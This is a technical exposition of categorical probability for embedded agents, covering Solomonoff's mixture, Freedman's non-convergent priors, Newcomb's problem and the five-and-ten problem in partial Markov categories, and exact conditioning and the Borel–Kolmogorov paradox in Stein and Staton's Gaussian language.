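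A single sample space also works if it is large enough. In *A Nominal Approach to Probabilistic Separation Logic*, Li, Aytac and colleagues (2024) take the space of infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1, and study sets on which the measurable rearrangements of that space act. They prove that the category of these sets is equivalent to a category of sheaves over varying probability spaces, so one can use a fixed or a growing source of randomness, whichever is more convenient.

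### Every program

A program is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many programs. By Aumann's theorem, any countable set of measurable functions has a suitable σ-algebra. A prior over programs is a list of weights, one for each program. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in the 1960s as a general solution to the problem of prediction.

Suppose the agent observes an endless sequence of bits, and let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the sequence begins with the finite string $x$. For a probability measure, the empty string has probability 1 and $\mu(x) = \mu(x0) + \mu(x1)$, since some bit must come next. A *semimeasure* $\nu$ satisfies only

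$$\nu(\text{empty string}) \leq 1, \qquad \nu(x) \geq \nu(x0) + \nu(x1).$$

The difference between the two sides of the second inequality is the probability that the sequence stops after $x$. There is a computable list $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$ of all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, by printing better and better lower bounds for each $\nu_i(x)$. Solomonoff's mixture, in its modern form, is

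$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(x), \qquad w_i = 2^{-K(i)},$$

where $K(i)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $i$, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. This condition keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

Because every term is non-negative, $M$ satisfies the *dominance inequality* $M(x) \geq w_i\,\nu_i(x)$ for all $i$ and $x$. If the true distribution is a computable measure $\mu$ with weight $w$, this is the inequality that bounded the agent's total surprise by $\log(1/w)$ in the discussion of realizability. Solomonoff turned it into a bound on prediction error. Over $n$ bits, the expected value of $\ln(\mu(x)/M(x))$ is at most $\ln(1/w)$. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit, and the expected value of each term is at least twice the expected squared error of that prediction (a case of Pinsker's inequality). Letting $n$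 grow,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \leq \tfrac12 \ln\frac1w = \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before the $t$-th and $K(\mu)$ for the value of $K$ at the place of $\mu$ on the list. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, the total is at most about 34.7. A prediction that is off by more than 0.1 contributes more than 0.01, so the expected number of such predictions, over all time, is below 3,500.

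The mixture has to include semimeasures because no computable list contains exactly the computable measures. If there were such a list, one could mix its members into a single computable measure that dominated them all. But every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Calculate the predictor's probability for the next bit closely enough to name a bit that it gives less than 0.6, output that bit, and repeat. The predictor's error is then above 0.4 at every step, forever, which the error bound would forbid if the predictor dominated every computable measure. To list all the measures one must also list programs that stop producing output at some point, and these programs account for the missing weight. (Reflective oracles, which matter for agents that predict each other, offer a way to fill it in.)

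Because of the missing weight, $M$ is not a state on endless sequences in a Markov category, where every process must produce an output. Counting finite sequences as possible outcomes fixes this. If a universal machine reads endless fair coin tosses as its input bits and prints bits, then $M(x)$ is, up to a constant factor, the probability that its output begins with $x$. The output may be finite or endless, and its distribution is an ordinary state in BorelStoch, the composite of the state of endless fair tosses with a deterministic map.

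There seems to be no published treatment of $M$ in a Markov category. The composition just described would work equally well with most deterministic maps in BorelStoch, which predict nothing. $M$ is special because it dominates everything a program can approximate from below, but the axioms refer neither to programs nor to inequalities between probabilities. Restricting the maps to computable ones would exclude the agent's predictions, because $M(1 \mid x)$ is a ratio of two numbers that programs can approximate only from below, and no program computes it to a given accuracy.

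### Priors that never find the truth

An agent with a space of hypotheses and a posterior for every observation can still fail to learn the truth from unlimited data, even if its prior rules nothing out. David Freedman showed in 1963 that such a prior is sufficient when the agent repeatedly draws from one unknown distribution over finitely many values, but not when there are infinitely many values. For the infinite case, he found a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, but whose posterior concentrates on a different distribution as the data accumulate.

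For example, suppose the data are independent whole numbers, and the true probability of $k$ is $\tfrac14(\tfrac34)^{k-1}$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$. For each $m$, let the hypothesis $q_m$ give every number above $m$ probability zero and rescale the true probabilities of the others so that they sum to one. The prior gives each $q_m$ the weight $2^{-2^m}$ and puts the rest, about 68%, on a false hypothesis $r$, under which $k$ has probability $\tfrac34(\tfrac14)^{k-1}$. As $m$ grows, $q_m$ gets arbitrarily close to the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability.

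Any $q_m$ not yet refuted predicts much better than $r$, and each observation multiplies the odds in its favour by about 9 on average. But the first number above $m$ refutes $q_m$. After 1,000 observations the largest number so far is typically around 25, and the weights of the unrefuted hypotheses add up to about $2^{-2^{25}}$, or roughly $2^{-33{,}000{,}000}$. The evidence in their favour is only about $9^{1000}$, or $2^{3170}$. The gap keeps widening, so the posterior probability of $r$ tends to 1.

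The agent follows Bayes' rule throughout, and its posteriors are conditionals in BorelStoch, so no axiom that holds in BorelStoch can rule out this failure. Quasi-Borel spaces and probability sheaves don't prevent it either, because both leave the probability theory of whole numbers unchanged. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, the posterior converges to the truth for every hypothesis outside a set of prior probability zero, so the agent is certain in advance that it will learn the truth. But the true distribution belongs to that exceptional set, since the prior gives weight only to the $q_m$ and to $r$.

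In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that prevents such failures for repeated independent observations. The prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose relative entropy from the truth is below any given positive bound, however small. Relative entropy here is the expected logarithm, under the truth, of the ratio between the true probability and the hypothesis's. It is infinite for every $q_m$, because each gives probability zero to numbers that do occur. Whether a prior meets the condition depends on its weights and on the truth, and choosing a category does not determine either one.

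Solomonoff's mixture avoids the problem if the environment is computable, because the truth itself then has positive weight. Some failures of realizability are harmless too. Suppose a coin's bias $\theta$ is a number that no program can compute, so that $M$ gives no weight to the true distribution. The uniform mixture over all biases, which is computable, still gives any string of $n$ tosses at least $1/(n+1)$ times its true probability. If this mixture has weight $w$ in $M$, the total expected squared error over the first $n$ tosses is at most

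$$\tfrac12\left(\ln\frac1w + \ln(n+1)\right),$$

and the average error per toss tends to zero. The agent needs some hypothesis that predicts almost as well as the truth. If every hypothesis loses a fixed amount to the truth on each observation, the corresponding bound grows in proportion to $n$ and guarantees nothing, which is the case that credal sets are meant for.

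## Newcomb's problem as conditioning on a constraint

An agent that studies the laws of its surroundings may find that they also cover its own behaviour. Both the agent and others can then have beliefs about its choices, as they do about other things. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*. William Newcomb posed it in 1960 but never published it, as Román (2025) notes in *Newcombs problem*. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

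An agent faces a transparent box holding 1 coin and an opaque box. It can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A very accurate predictor has already put 1000 coins in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all this.

| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 1000 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 1001 | 1 |

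*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on the agent's taking it, while *causal decision theory* recommends the action that would cause the best result. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) expresses the evidential calculation in string diagrams. Its journal successor, *Partial Markov Categories*, develops the mathematics further but leaves out the decision theory.

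### A test that can fail

In Di Lavore and Román's diagram, one box produces the agent's action and another the prediction, with no wire between them. The predictor's accuracy enters afterwards, as a constraint that the two outputs match. A Markov category has no room for such a constraint. A test that two values pass or fail would be a map $A \otimes A \to I$. But deleting the unit object does nothing, so the deletion axiom gives, for every map $f: X \to I$,

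$$f = \mathrm{del}_I \circ f = \mathrm{del}_X.$$

As Di Lavore and Román point out in a shorter version of their paper, the only test of this type is therefore the trivial one, which every pair of values passes.

For finite sets, one can get round this by using a deterministic map that outputs "same" or "different", taking a conditional given the output, and evaluating it at "same". This gives the right numbers, but the conditioning is an operation on a finished diagram. Di Lavore and Román want it to be a box inside the diagram that they can combine with other boxes, so they drop the deletion axiom.

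A *partial Markov category* has copying, deletion and conditionals, but its processes can fail to produce an output. In the main example, maps return *subdistributions*, whose weights may add up to less than one. The missing weight is the probability of failure. Composition works as in FinStoch, and $\mathrm{del} \circ f$ now gives the probability that $f$ succeeds. A *discrete* partial Markov category also has a *compare map* $\mathrm{cmp}: X \otimes X \to X$ for each object. For subdistributions,

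$$\mathrm{cmp}(x \mid x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = x_1 = x_2, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Comparing is commutative and associative, and comparing two fresh copies of a value returns the value. The remaining axiom, the Frobenius law, is

$$\mathrm{copy} \circ \mathrm{cmp} = (\mathrm{id} \otimes \mathrm{cmp}) \circ (\mathrm{copy} \otimes \mathrm{id}).$$

Comparing two values and copying the result is the same as copying the first value and comparing one of its copies with the second.

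*Partial Markov Categories* illustrates this with an old puzzle. A governor pardons one of three prisoners, A, B and C, at random. Prisoner A asks the warden to name someone who will be executed. The warden never lies and never names A, and tosses a coin to choose between B and C if both will die. The possible pairs of answer and pardoned prisoner are (B, A) and (C, A), with probability 1/6 each, and (C, B) and (B, C), with probability 1/3 each. The warden says "B". Comparing the answer with B removes the pairs where the answer is C, which leaves weight 1/6 on a pardon for A and 1/3 on a pardon for C. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives C a 2/3 chance of a pardon and A a 1/3 chance, the same as before the warden answered.

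That last step is *normalisation*. A normalisation of $f: X \to Y$ is any map $n(f)$ with

$$f(y \mid x) = n(f)(y \mid x) \cdot (\mathrm{del} \circ f)(x).$$

The normalization $n(f)$ always exists because it is a special case of a conditional. Where $f$ has positive total weight, $n(f)$ is $f$ divided by that weight. Where $f$ is certain to fail, both sides of the defining equation are zero, so $n(f)$ can be any distribution.

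Normalising the result partway through a calculation doesn't change the final answer, since $n(g \circ f) = n(g \circ n(f))$, but normalising each stage separately can change it. Suppose a fair coin picks A or B, and a later stage always lets A through but lets B through with probability 1/4. Normalising at the end gives A probability 4/5. Normalising the later stage first makes it always let B through too, which discards the evidence for A and leaves its probability at 1/2.

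### Bayes' theorem and two kinds of uncertain evidence

The *synthetic Bayes theorem* connects the compare map with the Bayesian inverse. Take a prior $p$ on $X$, a map $f: X \to Y$ that produces data, and a deterministic state $y$, which is the observed value. Run the model, keep the hidden value and compare the data with $y$. The theorem equates the result with the inverse evaluated at $y$, multiplied by the probability of seeing $y$:

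$$p(x)\, f(y \mid x) = f^\dagger(x \mid y)\,(f \circ p)(y).$$

The proof first uses the definition of the inverse to redraw the model so that the data come before the hidden value. The Frobenius law then moves the comparison in front of the copy that feeds the inverse. Since $y$ is deterministic, only $y$ passes the comparison and goes into the inverse. In the medical test of the first section, comparing the result with "positive" leaves weights of 0.0090 on sick and 0.0495 on healthy, and normalising gives the familiar 0.154 probability of being sick.

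The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what it observed. Suppose instead that the form is smudged and a clerk is "80% sure" it reads positive. The clerk's report could be either of two types of evidence, each with its own update rule.

*Pearl's update* applies if the smudge would look like this four times as often on a positive form as on a negative one. The evidence is then a map $q: Y \to I$, with weights 0.8 for positive and 0.2 for negative, and one normalises the prior times the weight that each hidden state passes on:

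$$\frac{0.01 \times (0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2)}{0.01 \times 0.74 + 0.99 \times 0.23} = \frac{0.0074}{0.2351} \approx 0.031.$$

*Jeffrey's update* applies if 80% is the probability that "positive" should have once everything has been taken into account, including how rare positive results are. The evidence is then a state on $Y$, and one feeds it through the inverse:

$$0.8 \times 0.154 + 0.2 \times 0.001 \approx 0.123.$$

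The same words can therefore mean a 3% or a 12% chance of disease. Pearl's rule combines the evidence from the smudge with the low rate of positive results, which gives the form only a 20% probability of being positive. Jeffrey's rule fixes that probability at 80%. Di Lavore and Román prove that the two rules agree in every discrete partial Markov category when the evidence is a single definite value. The rules take different types of input, which is useful for modelling an agent with unreliable sensors, because a modeller drawing the diagram's wires must decide whether a sensor supplies a likelihood or a final probability.

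### Solving Newcomb's problem

Di Lavore and Román also give a program for Newcomb's problem. It draws an action and a prediction independently, each with probability 1/2 for either option. It then imposes the constraint that the two are equal, observes that the action is some chosen $x$, and returns the payoff. The four pairs start with weight 1/4 each, and only $(x,x)$ satisfies both the constraint and the observation. After normalisation, the payoff is 1000 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so one-boxing is the better choice under this program. Any nonzero starting probabilities give the same result, because normalising cancels the surviving pair's weight.

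A less than perfect predictor is just as easy to treat. Let $a$ be the probability that the prediction matches the action, whichever action the agent takes. The conditional expectations are

$$E(\text{one-box}) = 1000a, \qquad E(\text{two-box}) = 1001(1-a) + a = 1001 - 1000a.$$

One-boxing has the higher value when $2000a > 1001$, or $a > 0.5005$. At $a = 0.9$ it is worth 900, against 101 for two-boxing. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than chance, because the opaque box can hold a thousand times as much as the other.

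The words "whichever action the agent takes" matter because overall accuracy does not determine the evidential answer. Suppose we instead soften the equality test, giving a pair weight 0.9 if it matches and 0.1 if it does not. This is evidence of Pearl's type, and its effect depends on the prior. If the program's prior for a prediction of one-boxing is 1 in 10,000 and its prior for each action is still one half, the predictor is right 90% of the time overall, but mainly because the constraint now makes the agent about 90% likely to two-box. Given one-boxing, the box is still unlikely to be full, and the expected payoffs are about 0.90 for one-boxing and 1.01 for two-boxing.

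### Cutting a wire

A causal decision theorist objects that none of this bears on the choice. The predictor has already made its prediction, and the opaque box is either full or empty. If it is full, two-boxing yields 1001 instead of 1000, and if it is empty, 1 instead of 0. One-boxers do leave richer on average, but that is because their opaque boxes were full more often. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended causal decision theory in 1978, replied to the argument from average winnings that irrational people will get rich if a predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality.

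Causal decision theory evaluates an action using an *intervention*, which sets the action from outside and leaves everything that doesn't depend on it unchanged. In a string diagram, we cut the wire leading into the action and attach the chosen value to the loose end. Otsuka, Hayashi and colleagues call this kind of operation "diagram surgery" in *Modeling Causal Processes*. In *Cyclic Causal Networks via Partial Markov Categories*, de Haan describes an intervention as the removal of a causal mechanism.

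Suppose the agent has a hidden disposition to one-box or two-box, each with probability 0.5, which determines its action. The predictor reads this disposition correctly with probability 0.9. Conditioning on the action gives expected payoffs of 900 for one-boxing and 101 for two-boxing, as before. Cutting the wire from the disposition to the action leaves the prediction at fifty-fifty, and the expected payoffs become 500 and 501. More generally, if the box is full with probability $q$, the expected payoffs after the cut are $1000q$ and $1000q + 1$, so two-boxing is better by one coin whatever $q$ is.

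Suppose instead that the predictor observes the action through a noisy channel from the future that is right with probability 0.9. The joint distribution of action and prediction is the same as in the first story. But here a wire runs from the action to the prediction, so intervening on the action can affect the prediction, and causal decision theory also arrives at 900 and 101. An intervention is therefore an operation on diagrams, and the joint distribution of action and prediction does not determine its result. Di Lavore and Román therefore suggest studying interventions in freely generated categories, where a map records the boxes it was built from. They leave a full comparison of the two theories to later work.

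The diagram for Newcomb's problem is ambiguous between the evidential and causal answers. The compare map is symmetric and has no causal direction. If we replace the action box with the value $x$ and leave the constraint in place, the prediction must equal $x$, which gives the evidential answer. If we impose the constraint first, keep the resulting probabilities for the prediction, and only then set the action, we get the causal answer. The formalism can state both calculations precisely, but the axioms of a partial Markov category don't determine which one gives the value of an action.

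Each theory has cases it seems to get wrong. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Di Lavore and Román assign smoking a utility of $1$ and cancer a utility of $-1000$. If 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer, an agent that conditions on its choice values smoking at $-799$ and abstaining at $-200$, although abstaining does not prevent cancer. Evidential theorists often reply that the agent can feel its own desire. If the gene influences the choice only through the desire, then once the agent has conditioned on the desire, the choice gives no further evidence about the gene, and the value of smoking is higher by $1$.

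Causal decision theory has trouble with *Death in Damascus*. Death, a perfect predictor, will wait for a merchant in Damascus or Aleppo. Escaping adds 1000 to the merchant's payoff, and travelling to Aleppo subtracts 1. Under conditioning, staying in Damascus is better, with a payoff of 0 instead of $-1$. But under an intervention, whichever city the merchant is sure he will choose, he does better by choosing the other, so neither plan is stable once he knows it. Di Lavore and Román add a coin that Death cannot predict, and evidential decision theory then recommends tossing it. If Death tosses a coin too, the merchant's expected payoff is 499.5 (the paper prints 445.5).

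### An agent that knows what it will do

The conditional values above require each action to have a positive probability. Di Lavore and Román ensure this by giving the agent's action an uninformative prior, which suits an onlooker who has not yet worked out what the agent will do. But an agent that has read the recommendation and knows it will follow it has a different prior. If it is certain that it will one-box, observing "two-box" leaves a total weight of zero, and their program would divide by this total when it normalises.

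The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent sees what is in both boxes, shows this even without such self-knowledge. Di Lavore and Román find that evidential decision theory still recommends one-boxing there, but their calculation ranks the actions without first conditioning on what the agent sees. If we condition on the second box being full, two-boxing has weight zero and no determinate value when the predictor is perfect. When the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, two-boxing has positive weight and is worth 1001, against 1000 for one-boxing, so the recommendation changes to two-boxing.

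The *five-and-ten problem* from the first section, in which an agent chooses between five and ten dollars, has no predictor. Suppose that the agent wants only money and is certain it will take the five. No published work seems to apply partial Markov categories to this case, but the calculation is short. Observing "ten" leaves the zero subdistribution, and every distribution over payoffs counts as a normalisation of it. If we choose the distribution that assigns probability 1 to 10 dollars, the agent takes the ten, so its certainty was wrong. Its certainty is correct if we instead choose the distribution that assigns probability 1 to 0 dollars, because the agent then compares 5 with 0 and takes the five, even though the ten would have paid more.

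Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent can reach this position by logic alone. Their agent knows its own source code and that of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent picks. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take five I get $x$, and if I take ten I get $y$". If it finds one with $x > y$, it takes the five, otherwise the ten. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take five I get 5, and if I take ten I get 0".

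1. Suppose that $P$ is provable. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.
2. The first half of $P$ is then true because the universe pays 5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the ten, and a false condition implies anything.
3. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true, and the agent's own logic can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$", it can prove $P$. So $P$ is provable, and the agent takes the five.

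Step 2 has the same freedom as normalisation, because a false condition is compatible with every consequence, just as a zero subdistribution is compatible with every posterior. Partial Markov categories do allow a check that ordinary conditionals lack. The total weight $\mathrm{del} \circ f$ is zero, so an agent that checks the weight before normalising can tell that its figure for the ten is meaningless, although the check does not supply the right figure.

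A common proposal is to make the agent slightly uncertain about its own action, since it can never be sure of its hardware. Normalisation then works, but Demski and Garrabrant object that the result may be unreasonable. Suppose the agent takes the ten only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, which happens one time in a thousand, and a damaged agent drops its money. Conditioning gives the five a value of 5 and the ten a value of 0, so the agent keeps taking the five. The diagram has the same shape as the one for the smoking lesion problem, with the damage as a common cause of the action and the bad result. Cutting the wire from the damage to the action gives the ten a value of 9.99.

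Demski and Garrabrant also consider *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent actually takes each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and learns from the results. This solves the five-and-ten problem if the agent plays often enough, but it can fail when someone predicts the agent. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. An occasional random theft might go unpunished, but the agent would not get the job if its policy were to steal.

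The same effect occurs in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor foresees the agent's habit but not its random departures from it. An agent that habitually one-boxes gets 1000 when it one-boxes and 1001 on the rare occasions when it two-boxes. If it learns from this and makes two-boxing its habit, the opaque box is empty from then on. It then gets 1 when it two-boxes and 0 when it occasionally one-boxes, so exploration never leads it back to one-boxing.

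Cutting a wire avoids dividing by the probability of the action, so even an agent that is certain of taking the five assigns the ten-dollar bill its proper value of 10. But someone has to supply the diagram. In FinStoch, an action box that always outputs "five" is the same state as the constant "five", so nothing in the category distinguishes a universe whose payout depends on the agent's action from one that pays 5 regardless, and the syntax has to mark where the agent sits. Demski and Garrabrant think most of the work is in dividing the universe into an agent and the rest, with a hole where the agent goes, and an embedded agent has to do this from inside the universe.

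If the predictor runs a copy of the agent's code, the diagram has two boxes containing the same program, so there is more than one place to make the replacement. Replacing only the box that makes the choice gives the causal answer. Replacing both gives 1000 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. The agent can work this out without assigning a probability to its own action.

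## Conditioning on an exact measurement

The agent in the five-and-ten problem had to divide by zero when it conditioned on an action it was certain not to take. An agent that measures a continuous quantity has to do this much more often, because every measurement gives an exact reading that had probability zero beforehand.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent standard normal variables. The agent learns that they are equal and wants to know what to believe about $X$. Two equally natural calculations give different answers, which is why the statisticians Proschan and Presnell discussed this example in 1998 and several later papers have used it.

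### Two posteriors for one event

Bayes' rule for densities needs a variable whose value the agent has observed. One candidate is the difference $D = X - Y$. Write $\varphi$ for the standard normal density. If $X = x$, then $D = d$ means $Y = x - d$, so the joint density of $X$ and $D$ is $\varphi(x)\,\varphi(x-d)$. Setting $d = 0$ gives

$$\varphi(x)^2 = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-x^2}.$$

Rescaled to have total 1, this is a normal density with mean 0 and variance $\tfrac12$, so the mean square of $X$ is $\tfrac12$.

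Another candidate is the ratio $R = X/Y$. If $X = x$, then $R = r$ means $Y = x/r$, and a small change $dr$ in the ratio moves $Y$ by $(|x|/r^2)\,dr$. The joint density of $X$ and $R$ is therefore $\varphi(x)\,\varphi(x/r)\,|x|/r^2$. Setting $r = 1$ and rescaling gives the density $|x|\,e^{-x^2}$. Substituting $u = x^2$, the mean square is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |x|^3 e^{-x^2}\, dx = \int_0^\infty u\, e^{-u}\, du = 1.$$

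$X - Y = 0$ and $X/Y = 1$ describe the same event, except at the point where both variables are zero. But conditioning on $X - Y = 0$ gives a density for $X$ that is highest at zero, while conditioning on $X/Y = 1$ gives one that vanishes there. The probability that $X$ lies between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ is about 11% given $X - Y = 0$ and about 1% given $X/Y = 1$.

The difference comes from the shapes of the regions around the line $x = y$. The points where $|X - Y|$ is below a small $\varepsilon$ form a strip of constant width. The points where $|X/Y - 1|$ is below $\varepsilon$ form a double wedge whose width grows in proportion to $|x|$. Both regions shrink to the line as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, but the wedge includes relatively more of the points far from the origin.

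There are many more answers than these two. For any positive function $w$, the variable $(X-Y)/w(X)$ is zero exactly when $X = Y$, and the same calculation gives a density proportional to $w(x)\,e^{-x^2}$. A suitable choice of $w$ gives any positive density for $X$. An agent that learns only that $X = Y$ therefore learns nothing about which value the two variables share.

This is the *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*. In the original version, a point is chosen uniformly on a globe, and someone learns which meridian it is on. If they treat this as a reading of the longitude, the probability that the point lies within 30 degrees of the equator is $\tfrac12$. If they reason that a meridian is a circle like any other and spread the probability evenly along it, the answer is $\tfrac13$ (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025, *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*).

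### Conditioning on a variable

Kolmogorov's response in 1933 was to rule out conditioning on a single event of probability zero taken by itself. One should instead condition on a variable $Z$, which yields a whole family of distributions, one for each value $z$. Such a family is a *disintegration* of the prior if each member is concentrated on the outcomes where $Z = z$ and if averaging the members over the distribution of $Z$ gives the prior back:

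$$P(A) = \int P(A \mid Z = z)\, P_Z(dz) \quad \text{for every event } A.$$

Both calculations above yield such a family. Given $D = d$, $X$ is normal with mean $d/2$ and variance $\tfrac12$. Since $D$ has variance 2, the mean square of $X$ averages to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac24 = 1$, as it should for a standard normal variable. Given $R = r$, the mean square of $X$ is $2r^2/(1+r^2)$, which also averages to 1 because $R$ and $1/R$ have the same distribution. Each family averages back to the prior, and the two differ only on the line where $D = 0$ and $R = 1$, which has probability zero.

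In 2024, Mosegaard and Curtis argued from the paradox that Bayesian inference with densities is inconsistent. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, reply that Bayesian inference conditions on the variable first and inserts the observed value afterwards. They also note that rescaling the variable leaves the posterior unchanged. Observing $2D$ or $D^3$ instead of $D$ changes only how fast the strips shrink. Observing $X^3 - Y^3$ does change the posterior, because the region around the line is then widest near the origin. It is so much wider there that, in the limit, the agent becomes certain that both variables are zero.

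An agent that knows which variable its sensor reports therefore has good reason to choose one family over the others. But the classical theory still does not determine the agent's belief after a particular reading, because a disintegration is unique only almost surely. Replacing the family's distribution at $d = 0$ with any other distribution on the line leaves every average correct. In practice, people pick the version that varies continuously with $d$, but the definition does not require this.

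In a Markov category, a disintegration is a conditional, here of the pair $(X, Y)$ given $D$. In BorelStoch, as in the classical case, this conditional is unique only up to a null set of values of $D$, so the posterior at $d = 0$ is left open. The conditional is unique in Gauss, the category of Gaussian maps, which fixes the posterior at $d = 0$.

### A language with exact conditions

Stein and Staton (2021), in *Compositional Semantics for Probabilistic Programs with Exact Conditioning*, use the good behaviour of Gauss to design a small programming language. A program can add numbers, multiply them by constants and draw standard normal variables. It can also contain the instruction $s =:= t$, which conditions on $s$ and $t$ being equal. While the program runs, the computer keeps a joint Gaussian distribution over everything drawn so far. To carry out $s =:= t$, it forms the difference $s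 - t$ and applies the standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian on a value. In the example, $X$ has variance 1, its covariance with $D$ is 1, and $D$ has variance 2, so the new variance of $X$ is

$$1 - 1 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12.$$

The language therefore uses the first reading. If a program returns $X + Y$ after the condition, the result has a variance of 2, the same as without the condition, because $X + Y$ is independent of $X - Y$. On the ratio reading, the mean square of the sum would rise to 4.

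Stein and Staton prove that programs satisfy a set of equations, so one can often find the posterior by rewriting the program. The main rules are as follows.

- One may reorder instructions if no instruction loses access to a value it needs.
- After $s =:= t$, one may replace $s$ with $t$ in the rest of the program.
- Drawing a normal variable and conditioning it to equal a constant $c$ amounts to setting it to $c$.
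- The condition $a =:= a$ has no effect, and $0 =:= 1$ makes the program fail.
- Two equations between linear expressions that have the same solutions impose the same condition.
- Rotating a list of independent standard normal variables does not change their joint distribution.

In the example, we can draw $u$ and $v$ independently and rotate them by 45 degrees to get $x = (v+u)/\sqrt2$ and $y = (v-u)/\sqrt2$. The condition $x =:= y$ has the same solutions as $u =:= 0$. The third rule then lets us set $u$ to 0, which leaves $x = y = v/\sqrt2$, with variance $\tfrac12$. This derivation uses no densities or limits.

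These steps can reduce any program without inputs either to failure or to a list in which each entry is a constant plus a weighted sum of independent normal variables. The reordering rule also has a practical use, which Stein and Staton illustrate in *Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions* (2024) with a 100-step random walk observed exactly at a few steps. The obvious program generates the whole walk and then imposes the observations. Reordering turns it into a program that imposes each observation as soon as the walk reaches it. An agent that reasons this way ends up with the same beliefs whether it processes its readings as they arrive or saves them for later.

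The condition $x =:= y$ is an instruction to change the distribution, whereas a test of whether $x$ equals $y$ returns an answer. That answer is "false" with probability 1, so a program that requires "true" rejects every run. According to Stein and Staton, the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox comes from confusing conditions with tests. The tests "is $x - y$ zero?" and "is $x/y$ one?" are equivalent for nonzero numbers, but one condition may replace another only if an invertible map turns the first observed quantity into the second. Doubling $D$ is such a map. No function of $D$ gives $R$, so conditioning on $D$ and conditioning on $R$ may have different effects, and they do in an extended language with division.

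The Gaussian language has no division, so the ratio reading never comes up. This makes the language consistent, but it does not show that the difference reading is right for an agent whose instrument measures ratios. The choice also depends on which quantities the agent treats as Gaussian. If $X$ and $Y$ are the logarithms of two lengths, then $X =:= Y$ conditions on the ratio of the lengths being 1, and the language cannot express the difference between the lengths.

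### Supports and the Cond construction

Stein and Staton obtain the language from a general construction, called *Cond*, that adds exact conditions to a Markov category. It has two steps.

1. A map from $A$ to $B$ becomes a map $f: A \to B \otimes K$ with an extra output $K$, together with a deterministic state $o$ on $K$, which is the value that the agent observes. To compose two such maps, one composes the underlying maps and collects their observations. At this stage, observations are only labels.
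2. Two programs without inputs count as equal if both fail or if both succeed with the same posterior. Two programs with inputs count as equal if they behave alike in this sense for every joint state that one can feed them, including states in which the input is correlated with something else.

The posterior in the second step is the conditional of the underlying map, evaluated at $o$. Conditionals are unique only almost surely, so this posterior is well defined only if almost surely equal maps must agree at $o$. Stein and Staton therefore say that a value $o$ lies in the *support* of a distribution $\mu$ if any two maps that are $\mu$-almost surely equal agree at $o$. The posterior is unique if the observed value lies in the support of the agent's prediction, and the program fails otherwise.

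In Gauss, the support of a distribution is the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space over which it spreads. The support of $D$ is the whole real line, so the observation $D = 0$ succeeds. In BorelStoch, a value is in the support only if it has positive probability. For example, the function that is 1 at zero and 0 everywhere else is almost surely equal to the constant function 0 with respect to $D$, but the two differ at zero, so zero is not in the support. A normal distribution gives every single value probability zero, so its support in BorelStoch is empty and $X =:= Y$ fails.

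So the category with more maps allows fewer exact conditions, because some of the additional maps distinguish a single point from its neighbours. An agent whose beliefs are all Gaussian can condition on any exact reading that its model allows. If it extends its model to all measurable kernels, it loses that ability, although its beliefs about the quantity have not changed.

Supports also distinguish two kinds of outcome with probability zero. For the agent that is certain to take five dollars, "ten" is outside the support in FinStoch, so conditioning on it fails in Cond. The reading $D = 0$ also has probability zero, but it is inside the support in Gauss, so the posterior is well defined.

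The construction works only if failure behaves consistently when one composes programs. To ensure this, Stein and Staton assume that a pair $(x, y)$ is in the support of a value and its image under a map $f$ exactly when $x$ is in the support of the value and $y$ is in the support of $f(x)$. They prove that Gauss, FinStoch and BorelStoch satisfy this condition. They also show that distinct kernels in these categories remain distinct under the construction.

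Cond discards how probable the evidence was, because a successful program without inputs is equal to its posterior. An agent needs this number to tell which of two models better predicted the reading. Stein and Staton (2024) link the automatic rescaling to the absence of programs that branch, or take different paths depending on a random value.

*Partial Markov Categories* also covers continuous observations. The compare map used for Newcomb's problem doesn't help here, because two independent normal draws are equal with probability zero. The paper instead takes any Markov category with conditionals and adds a formal observation for each deterministic state $o$. The only substantial axiom is that observing $o$ on one copy of a value and keeping the other copy is the same as observing $o$ and outputting a fresh $o$. The paper proves that every resulting process equals an observation followed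 by a conditional from the original category. A form of Bayes' theorem then holds without any assumption about supports.

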